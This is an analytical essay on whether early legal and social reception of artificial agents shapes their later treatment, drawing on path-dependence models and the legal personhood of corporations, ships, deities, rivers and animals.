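# How societies receive artificial agents, and whether early reception shapes later treatment

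## The question, the terms, and three ways early and later treatment can be linked

Artificial agents are human-made things that act, or seem to act, on their own: robots, chatbots, and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Their reception is how a society first classifies, treats and makes rules for them. In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics. The company continued to own and exhibit the robot much as before.

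Societies had dealt with non-human newcomers long before that. Companies, ships and municipalities all have legal standing. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam warned that the civil rights of robots might become a real problem sooner than people expected. *The History of AI Rights Research* (Harris, 2022) traces the academic discussion that followed. Writers in that discussion rely heavily on comparison, and four in five of the 270 publications whose text Harris searched mention animals.

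Whether we can learn anything about robots and chatbots from such comparisons depends on three claims. The first is that people's initial response to a newcomer shapes how they treat it later. The second is that novelty and sudden arrival change that response. The third is that a newcomer can have legal recognition without everyday acceptance, or the reverse.

The claim about first responses already guides advice on AI. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) recommend that a developer change a real system out of concern for its welfare to set a precedent, even if the change is small and its philosophical grounds are doubtful. They also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. Both recommendations make most sense if early steps last. Bostrom and Shulman present their propositions tentatively and offer no historical evidence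 that such precedents last.

### Recognition, acceptance and moral consideration

Formal recognition is a status that a statute, court ruling or official act gives a newcomer. Social acceptance is how people and institutions treat the newcomer in practice. American law classes a dog as property, but many households treat theirs as family. A company can have every right the law allows it and still find that no bank will open an account for it.

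Giving a being moral consideration means counting its own interests when deciding how to treat it. Harris's use of the term includes protection in a society's laws as well as in its social norms. But a law can protect a being without giving it moral consideration. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that American states began to forbid cruelty to animals as early as 1821, and that lawmakers often meant these statutes to protect public morality and the property of the animals' owners. Many of today's statutes protect animals for their own sake. Any rule against smashing delivery robots will be similarly ambiguous, since it may exist only to benefit the firm that owns them.

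Moral consideration also differs from moral status. As Bostrom and Shulman use the term, an entity has moral status if it or its interests matter morally to some degree for the entity's own sake. Moral consideration is about how people treat the entity, and an entity can have either without the other. So researchers can study how people receive chatbots without first settling whether any chatbot has experiences.

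### Two theories of the legal person

On the dominant view, a legal person is anything that can hold rights or duties under the law. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic statement of this view in 1909, and the legal scholar Visa Kurki later named it the orthodox view. Gray wrote of "rights and duties", but he made clear that a being with only rights or only duties is still a legal person. Biology plays no part in the definition. If a legislature placed a single legal duty on a chatbot itself, rather than on its maker or user, the chatbot would be a legal person whether or not it could think.

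Some courts have required a holder of rights to be able to bear duties. In 2014 a New York appellate court refused to treat a chimpanzee as a person for this reason. Liebman finds this inconsistent, because the same courts accept human infants as persons even though they bear no legal duties.

Kurki objects that the orthodox view, which equates persons with holders of rights or duties, gives an answer that lawyers reject under either of two rival theories of rights. The will theory holds that rights protect the choices of those able to choose. Infants cannot choose in the relevant sense, so they have no rights under this theory, yet every court treats them as persons. The interest theory holds that rights protect the interests of their holders. Anticruelty laws protect some interests of animals, so animals have rights under this theory, yet courts do not treat them as persons.

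Kurki's alternative is the bundle theory, on which personhood is a cluster of separate "incidents". The active incidents are legal competences, such as the ability to make a contract or start a lawsuit, and civil or criminal liability for one's actions. The passive incidents protect their holder and include protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity, standing in court, the capacity to own property, and freedom from being property. No single incident is necessary or sufficient for personhood. An adult of sound mind has nearly all of them. An infant has most of the passive ones and sues through a guardian, a human or organization legally appointed to act for someone who cannot.

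The incidents can also fall on beings whom the law does not treat as persons. American law held enslaved people criminally responsible while denying them almost every protection. Liebman recalls an 1859 case in which Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that an enslaved woman, Amy, was a "person" under a statute against stealing mail, although she was also property. The case is a reason to be wary of assuming that legal personhood is a benefit, because a legal system can impose the burdens alone.

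Kurki's *Legal Personhood* treats AI systems as one of three emerging categories of legal person, alongside animals and nature. His 2019 book has a chapter on them, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, which offers a framework for the debate without arguing for or against their personhood. The framework makes the question more exact, because rights and duties can be granted separately. A legislature could let an AI agent make contracts and answer for them in court while its owner remained free to delete it. Another could forbid deletion and grant nothing else. A title such as citizenship can bring hardly any rights or duties, and the robot Sophia was still property after receiving it. The framework also makes bans harder to interpret. Idaho and Utah have passed nonpersonhood statutes, which bar legal personhood for AI, animals and nature, but on Kurki's account a single right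 or duty does not amount to personhood.

### Early events that last

Path dependence is a process in which early events affect the outcome more than later events of the same size. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, distinguishes a broad and a narrow sense of the term. In the broad sense, what happened earlier affects what can happen later. In the narrow sense, each step in a direction makes the next step in that direction more likely and makes it harder to turn back. He adopts the narrow sense because the broad one means little more than that history matters.

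Mathematicians illustrate the narrow sense with the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats. Here a red ball stands for a decision that counts a robot's own interests, and a blue ball for a decision that treats it as equipment. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. After a second red, 3/4 of the balls are red.

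That figure is also the expected share in the long run. With R red balls among N, the next draw adds a red with probability R/N, so the expected share after the draw is (R + R/N)/(N + 1), which simplifies to R/N. Each draw changes the actual share, but the expected change is zero. Individual runs still vary widely. After two early reds, blue still has a one in eight chance of ending up in the majority.

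If the urn starts with 50 red balls and 50 blue, the same two red draws leave 52 reds among 102, and the expected long-run share of red moves only from 0.50 to 0.51. An urn that began with one ball of each colour would also hold 50 of each after 98 evenly divided draws, so the calculation shows how little two red draws matter when they come late. It can also represent a newcomer who arrives in a society that already has many precedents to draw on. Lawmakers who regard a chatbot as unprecedented are close to the two-ball case, while those who place it under product liability, with its long record of rulings, are closer to the 100-ball case. Anyone who believes that the first decisions about AI will affect its treatment for generations is assuming that few existing precedents apply.

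Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objects that the urn is a weaker model of history than its users suppose. Early draws change the odds of later ones, but once the number of balls drawn of each colour is known, their order makes no further difference. Three reds followed by a blue leave the same urn as a blue followed by three reds, and the two sequences are equally likely (each has a 1/20 chance). Historians usually mean something stronger when they say that early events matter, so Page builds another urn, in which the first ball drawn determines the colour of about half of all the balls ever added, the second about a quarter, and so on. For an early choice to have this kind of influence in a society, he argues, routines, social connections or habits of thought have to build up around it.

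Pierson looks for that build-up in four conditions that the economist Brian Arthur had identified in technology: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and self-fulfilling expectations. All four could plausibly arise around artificial agents. A state that creates a register of robots pays to set it up once, and insurers and lawyers then learn its categories and gain from sharing them. Expectations work through the perceived norm, which is what a person believes most others approve of, as distinct from their own attitude. If the clerks in a complaints office all believe their colleagues would laugh at a complaint on behalf of a chatbot, they will all turn it away, even those who privately think it reasonable.

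Pierson argues that politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. Laws bind even the people who dislike them, whereas a dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere. Politics also has no prices to show when a policy has failed. Politicians who make a change face its drawbacks now, while the benefits go to their successors. Those who design institutions often deliberately make them hard to change, to constrain rivals who may govern next.

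The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued that avoidable lock-in is rare, because investors who foresee a better option will pay to reach it. Pierson grants that the argument has some merit for firms choosing a technology, but he thinks it has little force for institutions, since nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital on its future returns. He concedes in a footnote that governments can sometimes order a switch from one path to another, as when Britain adopted the metric system. He considers that a modest example, because switching was cheap and the difficulty was getting everyone to switch together.

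Pierson's argument is about the conditions under which early choices last, and he does not measure how often they do. His most concrete evidence comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of very large American voluntary associations. Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 kept more than 1 percent of the population as members (0.5 percent for single-sex groups) for at least five decades, and ten were still above that threshold a century or more after their founding. Steady demand for what these associations offered could also explain why they lasted so long.

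### Early shocks that fade

Suppose that 40 percent of a town's residents would object to delivery robots on the pavement even once the robots were familiar, and that a sudden launch pushes the figure to 60. Write x(t) for the share who object at time t, m for the level to which opinion tends (here 40), and r for the fraction of the gap that survives one step. Then

x(t+1) = m + r(x(t) − m).

With r = 0.7, the 20-point gap shrinks to 14 points after one step, 9.8 after two and 6.9 after three. After ten steps it is about half a point (20 × 0.7¹⁰) and the share is 40.6 percent, so a survey taken then would show almost no effect from the launch.

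Two common ideas about new technology fit this equation. A novelty effect is a change in behaviour that comes from newness and fades with familiarity. An abrupt introduction is one that happens too fast for habits and rules to adjust gradually. In the fading model, a more abrupt introduction produces a larger shock but does not change m, so treatment is rougher at first but ends up the same.

How long the gap lasts depends on r and on whether a step is a week or a decade. At r = 0.7, half the gap is gone in just under two steps. At r = 0.95, that takes between 13 and 14 steps, and 12 of the 20 points remain after ten. A study that ended then could easily report a lasting effect, even though the gap was still fading. Even when the gap fades, those who bear the brunt of the hostility are harmed in the meantime. At r = 0.7, the gaps add up to about 67 points over all steps, equivalent to the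 full 20-point shock lasting more than three steps.

Page gives a general reason to think early effects may fade. He cites the Ergodic Theorem, which he calls one of the most important and most neglected theorems for historical analysis. It applies to processes that have a finite number of possible states and fixed rules for moving between them, and in which every state can eventually lead to every other. Such a process settles into a single long-run pattern. Early events still affect what happens next, possibly for a long time, but they do not affect that pattern. Anyone who claims a permanent effect has to show that one of the conditions fails, for instance because a choice changed the rules or permanently removed an alternative. Page adds that the process can take so long to settle that the long-run pattern is useless as a prediction. This matters in law, where few decisions are strictly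 irreversible but many take generations to reverse.

An early response may also provoke its opposite. In Page's Balancing Process, each draw from an urn adds a ball of the colour not drawn, so an urn that is 60 percent red drifts back towards an even split. Liebman describes the nonpersonhood statutes as a backlash against campaigns to extend personhood. A backlash satisfies the broad sense of path dependence, because the earlier event helped to cause the later one, but it conflicts with the narrow sense, in which a first step towards recognition should make the next one easier.

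### A constant cause

Early and later treatment can be alike because they share a cause, even if the first doesn't influence the second. For example, an industry might make its money by owning robots. In the first year, its lobbyists obtain a rule that robots are property. Twenty years later, the same firms, with the same money at stake, resist a proposal to limit what owners may do to robots. Harsh treatment has followed a harsh early rule, but the rule didn't cause it. If the rule had failed by one vote, the firms would have tried again the next year, and later treatment would have been much the same.

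In Page's urn model for this situation, the Bernoulli Process, the contents never change because each drawn ball goes back and no new ones are added. He thinks the victory of petrol cars over steam and electric ones may fit this model, although writers on technology often explain such cases by path dependence. All three kinds of car became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars sold better at first. But most Americans lived in the country, and drivers could carry petrol in a can. Page suggests that if the history were rerun a million times, petrol would win almost every time. This is an untested judgement, but it does show that self-reinforcing growth does not prove that the early lead mattered.

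Explanations from a constant cause appeal to social scientists because they make history unnecessary. Pierson borrows a comparison from the sociologist George Homans. A navy that wants to know whether a ship will set off magnetic mines can measure the ship's charge today and ignore the events that produced it. Likewise, if a present interest fully explains present treatment, we can ignore the first reception. Pierson warns that people too readily infer the interest from the outcome. An arrangement may serve somebody well today even though it began by accident and others adapted to it later.

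### Evidence that would tell them apart

A correlation between early and later treatment cannot show whether one shapes the other, however many countries it covers. Suppose each of a large number of countries has a Bernoulli urn, whose contents never change, and the share of red balls varies across countries so that every value between 0 and 1 is equally common. Two red draws in a row then occur in one country in three, and three in a row in one country in four, so among countries that begin with two reds, the third draw is red in 3/4 of cases. A Pólya urn, where each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour, gives the same probabilities for sequences of any length if it starts with one ball of each colour. Early reds make later reds more likely in the Pólya urn, whereas in the Bernoulli urns they are only evidence that the country's share of red balls is high. A record of the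 draws alone cannot distinguish these two explanations.

Evidence of other kinds can, because the models part company once something disturbs the process from outside.

| What happens | Pólya urn | Fading shock | Constant cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| By accident, two similar societies respond differently at first | The gap lasts, on average | The gap shrinks by the same proportion at each step | The accident leaves later treatment as it was |
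| The same outside push comes late instead of early | It moves the final outcome less | It leaves more trace at any given later date | It makes no difference at either time |
| The interest behind the treatment disappears | Treatment mostly stays as it was | Treatment drifts to a new level | Treatment changes with the interest |

Accidents are the most valuable of these and the hardest to find. A close vote or an arbitrary starting date sometimes gives two similar places different rules for reasons unrelated to their interests or attitudes. An experimenter can create such an accident by randomly assigning how each participant first meets a robot, which rules out a constant cause as the source of any difference between the groups. But experimenters can seldom follow participants for long. A study needs at least three measurements to distinguish a gap that fades slowly from one that lasts,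 spread over a period long enough for a fading gap to close.

Historians can test whether a constant interest explains a rule's survival by looking at cases where that interest has disappeared. If officials still enforce a rule after the trade that wanted it has died out, that trade's interest cannot explain why the rule persists. Historians can then look for what Pierson, following other political scientists, calls mechanisms of reproduction, which are the investments, skills and further rules that have come to depend on the first one. Attempts at reversal also help show how much depends on an earlier choice. An easy reversal, as with the metric system, suggests that little did.

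A single society may also follow different models in different areas. Pierson's case for lock-in is strongest for formal institutions. He extends it to basic political outlooks, which he considers hard to change once formed, but a resident's unease during a robot's first week on the pavement is not really an outlook of that kind. If a legislature acts while the unease is at its height, the resulting statute could outlast the feeling by decades. Formal recognition and social acceptance would then diverge simply because they change at different speeds.

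## Legal history: companies, ships, temple deities and rivers as persons

Legal records cover centuries, far longer than any study of attitudes, so they are a good place to look for a formal status that became entrenched or lapsed. But they are biased towards disputes that somebody had a reason and the money to bring, and they document what judges ordered much better than what people did afterwards.

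### Companies

Medieval church lawyers wanted a monastery or cathedral chapter to keep its land after the monks or canons who had acquired it died. They treated the institution as a *persona ficta*, a person that exists only because the law supposes it to. Historians usually trace the idea to Pope Innocent IV, who reasoned in the 1240s that the Church could not excommunicate such a body because it had no soul. The chapter could still own property and go to court through its officers, so lawyers were already granting some of what Kurki calls the incidents of personhood and withholding others.

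In England a business could become a legal person only by royal charter or Act of Parliament. The Bubble Act of 1720 forbade promoters to act as a company with transferable shares without one or the other, and Parliament did not repeal it until 1825. Older histories present the Act as a panicked response to the South Sea crash that set British companies back by a century, which would make it an excellent example of a hostile first reception with lasting effects. The economic historian Ron Harris doubts that the crash prompted the Act or that the Act held companies back so much. Parliament passed it in June 1720, while share prices were still rising, and he argues that the South Sea Company wanted it to keep rivals away from investors' money. Prosecutors hardly ever used it, and businesses that needed outside capital raised it through large partnerships and trusts. If he is right, the Act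 did not shape very much, even though it stayed in force for 105 years.

American companies gained many of their rights through lawsuits. In 1816 New Hampshire's legislature tried to take control of Dartmouth College by rewriting its charter, and the college's trustees sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them in 1819 because the charter was a contract the state could not alter. Forrest (2024), in *Of Another Mind*, reads the decision as an early acknowledgement that the college had rights separate from those of its trustees. Others think the rights belonged to the trustees.

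Lawyers usually cite *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad* (1886) for the rule that companies enjoy equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868 to protect people freed from slavery. The case was a tax dispute. The Court ruled for the railroad on a narrow ground, the assessment of its fences, and its opinion did not decide whether a company is a person. The rule comes from a remark that Chief Justice Morrison Waite made before oral argument, which the court reporter printed in the notes at the head of the published case. Within three years the Court was citing the case as if it had settled the point.

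If the reporter had left the remark out, another case would probably have supplied the rule before long. The railroads had already argued the same point in an earlier case, Justice Stephen Field had accepted it while sitting in a lower court, and the railroads had the money to keep arguing it. So although the remark looks like a chance first draw from the Pólya urn, this is what we would expect if a constant interest was at work.

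The constitutional scholar Adam Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the US Supreme Court decided 312 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of companies and 28 on the rights of Black Americans. These figures count cases regardless of outcome, so they measure access to the Court better than success there. Access still mattered because each new case gave the Court a chance to extend companies' rights. In 1906 the Court protected companies against unreasonable searches, though it denied them the privilege against self-incrimination. In 2010 *Citizens United* extended their freedom to spend money on political speech.

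### The people behind the company

Writers on AI often cite the company as proof that a legal person need not be human. O'Keefe (2018), in *On the (in)applicability of corporate rights cases to digital minds*, objects that the comparison fails when we consider why companies won their rights. He draws on Winkler's book *We the Corporations*, which argues that the Supreme Court has only occasionally relied on the idea that a company is itself a person, and has more often let companies assert rights that their members already had.

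O'Keefe lists several cases that fit this pattern. In an early dispute over the Bank of the United States, the Court held that federal judges' power to hear a company's lawsuit depended on the individuals who made up the company. Later it allowed the NAACP, the civil rights organization, to assert its members' First Amendment rights. In *Citizens United*, the majority described companies as associations of citizens and objected that the law penalized them for taking corporate form. O'Keefe reads the Dartmouth College case the same way, treating the trustees as the holders of the rights.

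AI systems are not made up of people who already have rights, as companies are made up of shareholders. O'Keefe concludes that granting AI systems personhood for practical reasons, such as giving accident victims somebody to sue, would probably not on its own bring those systems any closer to legal protection. He considers animals a better comparison.

The objection is persuasive about constitutional rights, although it rests on one scholar's account of one country's highest court, and Forrest's reading of Dartmouth College shows that not all lawyers share that account. It has less force against the ordinary legal powers of a person, such as owning property and making contracts. Legislatures give companies these powers because doing so is convenient for trade, and they could give them to AI agents whether or not the agents had shareholders.

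AI agents also have owners, who could assert their own rights through them. Tech Policy Press quotes the researchers Abeba Birhane, Jelle van Dijk and Frank Pasquale, who think corporate rights are a better legal analogy for robot rights than human rights are. The article cites their view as part of a case against AI rights, and it is compatible with O'Keefe's view, though it sounds like the opposite. If courts treat an artificial person's rights as those of the humans behind it, a chatbot's owner might win protection for the chatbot's output as the owner's own speech, without the chatbot itself gaining any rights.

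Legal persons without shareholders are a test of O'Keefe's explanation of why companies did well. If he is right, such persons should do badly unless other people with rights of their own support them.

### Ships and objects that killed

In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that natural objects should have legal rights. According to Distillations, he pointed out that ships and companies already had them, so an inability to speak was no reason to deny streams and forests standing in court.

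A ship's legal status, however, consists mostly of burdens. When a shipowner fails to pay for repairs, the creditor can sue the vessel itself. A court officer arrests the ship in harbour, and unless the owner posts security, the court can sell it and pay the claimants from the proceeds. This gives creditors a remedy when the ship is in port but its owner may be unknown or on another continent. American judges treated ships as separate enough from their owners to be punished for acts the owners knew nothing about. In 1844 the Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture of a brig, the *Malek Adhel*, because its captain had attacked other vessels, even though the owners were innocent and contested the case.

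English judges eventually gave up the fiction that a ship is a person. In 1998 the House of Lords ruled that the real defendants in a suit against a ship are its owners. Courts went on arresting ships as before, so the change mainly affected how lawyers described the practice.

English law treated some lethal objects in a similar way. From the Middle Ages, a coroner's jury could declare a cart or a horse that had killed someone a deodand, meaning a thing given to God. The Crown then took the object or, more often, its value as set by the jury. By the eighteenth century juries usually set trivial sums, but railway deaths led them to set large ones again. After a crash near Sonning on Christmas Eve 1841, a jury set a deodand of £1,000 on the engine and wagons of a Great Western train. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846, sixteen years after the first inter-city railway opened. In the same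 year it gave the families of people killed through negligence a right to claim damages.

Under the urn model, a rule backed by some six centuries of decisions should have been very hard to change. It disappeared soon after a new technology turned it from a nominal charge into a real cost for a powerful industry. Novelty did change the response, though it seems to have done so through money at least as much as through fear. The reform also shifted attention from the object to its operator. A pedestrian injured by a delivery robot today would likewise sue the firm operating it.

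### Temple deities

Hindu worshippers had long given land and jewels to deities, and under British rule the courts had to decide who owned the gifts. In *Mullick v. Mullick* (1925), several relatives who took turns conducting the worship of a family idol in Calcutta disagreed about whether one of them could move it to his own house during his turn. The Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for India, held that the idol was a legal entity with its own interests, and that its will about its location should be respected.

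An idol normally acts through a *shebait*, a manager who looks after its worship and property. In this case the dispute was between the managers themselves, so the Privy Council sent the case back to let someone with no stake in the outcome represent the idol. An AI developer that acted as legal guardian for its own chatbot would have a similar conflict of interest.

Legal personhood can decide who gets land. In 1989 a retired judge sued on behalf of the infant god Ram for a site in Ayodhya that Hindus and Muslims had contested for more than a century. Three years later a crowd demolished the sixteenth-century mosque that stood there. In 2019 the Supreme Court of India awarded the site to the deity, told the government to create a trust to manage it, and ordered that the Muslim litigants receive five acres elsewhere. The deity's lawyers had also asked the Court to recognize Ram's birthplace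 as a legal person. The judges refused, partly because making the land a legal person would defeat every competing claim to it.

The judges explained a deity's legal personality as a way to protect devotees' gifts and the purposes for which they were given. A deity has devotees rather than shareholders, so O'Keefe's explanation applies here in a looser form, in which the people behind a legal person need not own it. Worshippers treated idols as the owners of their offerings long before any colonial court agreed. The usual story about AI rights reverses this order, with a court ruling coming first and the public expected to follow.

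### Rivers in New Zealand and India

Stone had hoped to influence a case in which the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, was trying to stop a Walt Disney resort in a California valley. The club lost in the Supreme Court, though Justice William Douglas drew heavily on Stone in his dissent. Disney eventually abandoned the resort because of regulatory obstacles and environmental opposition, so the valley gained protection without any change in its legal status.

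The Whanganui River in New Zealand gained legal personality through a settlement between the Crown and Māori. Whanganui iwi, or tribes, had fought for recognition of their relationship with the river since the 1870s, according to the NZ Herald. Reynecke describes that status as a novel compromise between the two sides and asks whether it might be purely symbolic. New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (2017) contains support for either answer.

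The Act makes the river a legal person with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. It transfers the Crown-owned parts of the riverbed to the river, with some exceptions such as roads and railways, and forbids the sale of the transferred parts. The river has two guardians. The iwi with interests in the river nominate one, and a government minister nominates the other. Officials who make decisions affecting the river under certain other laws must take its status into account and explain in writing how they have done so.

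New Zealand's Parliament also set specific limits. It left existing permits and private property rights in place and created no rights in the water. Nobody needs the guardians' consent to take or dam the water or discharge into it, although they may need consent to use the riverbed. Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the headwaters to generate electricity, kept its permits and can appoint one of up to 17 members of the group that writes the river's strategy.

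Under New Zealand planning law, an authority considering a project normally disregards its effects on anyone who has agreed to it in writing. One clause makes an exception for the Whanganui River, requiring the authority to consider the effects on the river even if its guardians have agreed to the project. A similar clause for an AI agent would prevent its guardian from signing away its protections.

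The river also has a NZ$30 million fund, from which applicants compete for grants. The guardians cannot simply spend the Crown's contribution on their own work, but they can use the income from it and any money from other sources.

Most of the evidence about what followed comes from interviews. *Yale researcher studies impact of Whanganui River's legal personhood* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that Raffaele Sindoni, a doctoral student at Yale, spent five months in Whanganui and interviewed about 40 people, including iwi leaders, farmers, councillors and members of parliament. His preliminary findings describe a slow cultural shift in which local officials are reconsidering their obligations to the river and farmers are, sometimes reluctantly, rethinking their relationship with land and water. An earlier study, which appeared on Resilience, drew on more than 30 interviews from late 2022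 and early 2023. It put less weight on the river's legal personality than on Māori law and the way local people carry out the Act. The organization that manages the settlement for the iwi supported the study.

Interviews conducted after the Act cannot show how much of the shift it caused, since decades of campaigning and negotiation may also have changed the interviewees' minds. They also cannot show whether the river is cleaner. They suggest that social acceptance can lag years behind a formal status but still grow. Local leaders also tried to make the status seem less strange. The Whanganui Chronicle reported that Gerrard Albert, who chaired the organization managing the settlement, told councillors soon after the Act passed that legal personhood was part of everyday life.

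On 20 March 2017, the day the Whanganui Act received royal assent, the High Court of the Indian state of Uttarakhand declared the Ganges and the Yamuna legal persons. A resident had sued over illegal building, and the judges themselves introduced the idea of personhood, drawing on the cases about idols. They named state officials as guardians. The state government appealed, asking who would pay for flood damage and how one state could act for rivers that cross several. India's Supreme Court stayed the ruling in July.

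New Zealand's negotiators had dealt with liability in advance. The Whanganui's guardians are not personally liable if they act in good faith, and the Crown keeps certain liabilities for the riverbed. The two cases are close to a comparison of gradual and abrupt introduction of the same status, and the gradual one has lasted. But much else differed. The Indian guardians had not asked for the job, and the Ganges serves far more people than the Whanganui.

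### Ecuador

In 2008, Ecuador's voters approved a constitution that recognizes rights of nature throughout the country. Indigenous organizations and environmental advocates helped shape the text. It gives nature the right to exist, to maintain and regenerate its cycles, and to be restored after damage. Anyone can go to court to enforce these rights, even without having suffered harm. The constitution doesn't give each river or forest its own guardian.

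*How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature* (Kauffman and Martin, 2023) examines the rulings in 55 lawsuits that invoked these rights up to early 2022. Early suits by citizens' groups mostly failed, so the groups brought fewer. The state sometimes invoked nature's rights for its own purposes, and it always won when it did. Half of the lawsuits date from 2019 or later, when a wide range of plaintiffs sued and mostly won.

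Cepeda-Hanley gives a bleaker account of the early years in *Pacha Mama vs. the State*, an article for the advocacy group Earth Law Center. She writes that courts decided only one case in nature's favour during Rafael Correa's presidency, from 2007 to 2017. That is hard to reconcile with the state's victories, or with a 2015 Constitutional Court ruling that a shrimp farmer had to leave an endangered mangrove forest. Kauffman and Martin's review of all 55 cases is the better guide.

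Kauffman and Martin argue that the state's self-interested victories helped later plaintiffs by creating precedents and making judges think about what nature's rights required. They also give a political explanation. In August 2018 a transitional council dismissed all nine judges of the Constitutional Court for lack of independence, and a new court took office in January 2019. The share of cases reaching the Constitutional Court was 38 percent before 2018 and has been 63 percent since 2019.

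Ecuador is some evidence against the idea that first responses last. The early defeats had begun to reinforce themselves by discouraging further lawsuits, yet the trend reversed within a few years of the change of judges. Kauffman and Martin believe the state's early victories made this easier. They may be right, but those victories came in the same courts and the same years as the defeats, so we can't tell from the timing how much the victories contributed.

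Court decisions in one country have also encouraged recognition in others. When a provincial court in Ecuador cancelled 52 gold mining concessions on the land of the Cofán people in 2018, it cited a Colombian ruling on the Atrato River that had itself cited Ecuador. OpenGlobalRights' *Are Rights of Nature Working?* counts 493 proposals for rights of nature in 44 jurisdictions and international bodies by January 2024, about three-quarters of them successful. Increasing returns would produce this kind of growth, since each new ruling gives lawyers elsewhere something to cite. Growing environmental concern could produce it too, and many of the proposals come from campaigners who know one another.

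The Cofán case is also relevant to O'Keefe's argument because the Cofán sued over violations of their own rights to consultation, clean water and a healthy environment, as well as the river's rights. Kauffman and Martin find that Indigenous communities have brought many more such cases since 2016, with success against mining and oil extraction. Ecuador's constitution allows claims based on nature's rights alone, but some of the strongest cases were brought by people whose own rights were also at stake.

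### Court orders and compliance

The first successful suit on behalf of an ecosystem in Ecuador concerned the Vilcabamba River, into which a provincial government was dumping debris from a road. A court ordered the government to stop and to prepare a plan to repair the damage. According to Cepeda-Hanley, the government largely ignored the ruling.

The results were better at Los Cedros, a cloud forest where the state mining company and its partners held exploration permits. In 2021 the Constitutional Court cancelled the permits and prohibited all mining in the forest. Researchers at New York University visited the site in 2022 and 2024 and interviewed people involved in enforcing the ruling. They reported in OpenGlobalRights that mining operations had stopped within a month of the ruling. But by June 2024 the environment ministry had still not put in place the management plan with community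 participation that the ruling required. Monitoring for illegal activity had fallen to a small scientific station, which considered its resources inadequate.

Oil drilling has proved harder to stop. In August 2023 nearly 60 percent of voters backed an end to drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, and the Constitutional Court gave the government a year to dismantle the operation. By May 2026 the government had closed 10 of the 247 wells.

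In these three cases, an order worked when it cancelled a permit that a business needed to operate, but worked badly when it required a public body to spend money or give up revenue. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. An AI agent with a legal right to keep running would still need somebody to pay for its computing, and a court ruling alone would not guarantee that.

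Ecuador's constitution still recognizes the rights of nature, but much of the system for enforcing them is gone. President Daniel Noboa dissolved the environment ministry in July 2025 and gave its functions to the ministry responsible for energy and mines. In February 2026 the National Assembly voted by 77 to 70 to reduce environmental licensing requirements for mining, and opponents have challenged the law before the Constitutional Court. In November 2025 more than 60 percent of voters rejected Noboa's proposal for an assembly to rewrite the constitution, although the strongest opposition that day was to a separate plan to allow foreign military bases.

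### Whether personhood weakens public support

Recognition and acceptance can diverge for reasons other than poor enforcement. In an essay on her book *Legal Rights for Rivers*, the legal scholar Erin O'Donnell (2018) argues that giving nature legal rights can weaken public support for protecting it. When the law treats the environment as an object, people see it as weak and therefore worth protecting. Once it becomes a legal subject that can own property and sue, they may conclude that it can look after itself.

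O'Donnell's evidence comes from environmental water managers in Australia and the United States. These organizations are legal persons that have spent more than two decades acquiring water rights from farmers to leave the water in rivers that need it. They can bring farmers, anglers and conservationists together, but they also compete with farmers for water, which can make the river look like a rival buyer. She stresses that a loss of support is not inevitable.

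The argument may apply less well to rivers whose legal personhood takes a different form. The Whanganui has no water rights to trade, so it cannot compete with farmers as the water managers do, and Sindoni's early findings suggest that its neighbours are slowly taking on more responsibility. In Ecuador, fifteen years after nature gained its rights, most voters chose to stop the drilling in Yasuní. Neither case looks like complacency, but neither shows that O'Donnell is wrong, because support might have been even higher without the new status. A proper test would track public support before and after recognition and compare it with support for similar rivers that remained objects in law.

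If she is right, the effect should depend on which rights and powers a legal person receives. The power to buy, sell and sue makes its holder look self-sufficient, while protection from harm alone does not. An AI agent that could hold money and hire lawyers might therefore lose public sympathy that one with fewer legal powers would keep.

### Happy the elephant

O'Keefe suggested animals as the best guide to the treatment of digital minds. The best-known American attempt to win personhood for an animal failed. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, asked the New York courts to move an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo to a sanctuary. It relied on habeas corpus, the procedure by which a court orders the release of someone held unlawfully. The state's highest court refused in June 2022, by five votes to two.

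The majority held that habeas corpus exists to protect the liberty of human beings. It also argued that freeing Happy would force courts to reconsider whether people may keep pets, use service animals or put other animals to work, which would destabilize society. The dissenters replied that judges had once used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law classed as property.

When a claimant belongs to a numerous and useful group, the consequences of recognizing it as a person count against it, however strong its own claim. The early railroads never faced this argument, because recognizing a company deprives nobody of property. Software can be copied, so a court that freed one AI agent would immediately have to consider thousands of identical agents.

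But the consequences of a ruling depend on how much it grants. In the same year, Ecuador's Constitutional Court held that the rights of nature protect individual animals as well as species. The case concerned Estrellita, a woolly monkey who died in a zoo after officials took her from the woman who raised her. The Court did not forbid farming or eating animals. Such a narrow protection would not have moved Happy to a sanctuary, but it avoids most of the disruption the New York judges feared.

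The animal advocate Tobias Leenaert draws a lesson about timing from Happy's case. In *We waited too long to take animal sentience seriously*, he argues that once people depend on a being, they have every incentive to interpret doubtful evidence as a sign that it cannot suffer. Protection is easier to secure before people come to depend on the being, so he wants at least some people to work on the moral status of AI systems now. This is a stronger reason to act early than the hope that a precedent will last, because it identifies what would make later action harder.

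We cannot conclude from Happy's case that earlier action would have worked. Farmers, zoos and pet owners in 2022 had much the same interest in owning animals as their predecessors had centuries earlier, so an early ruling in favour of animals might not have lasted long. Campaigns for animals and rivers have already helped provoke the nonpersonhood statutes.

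## Law-making about machines: status granted and status refused

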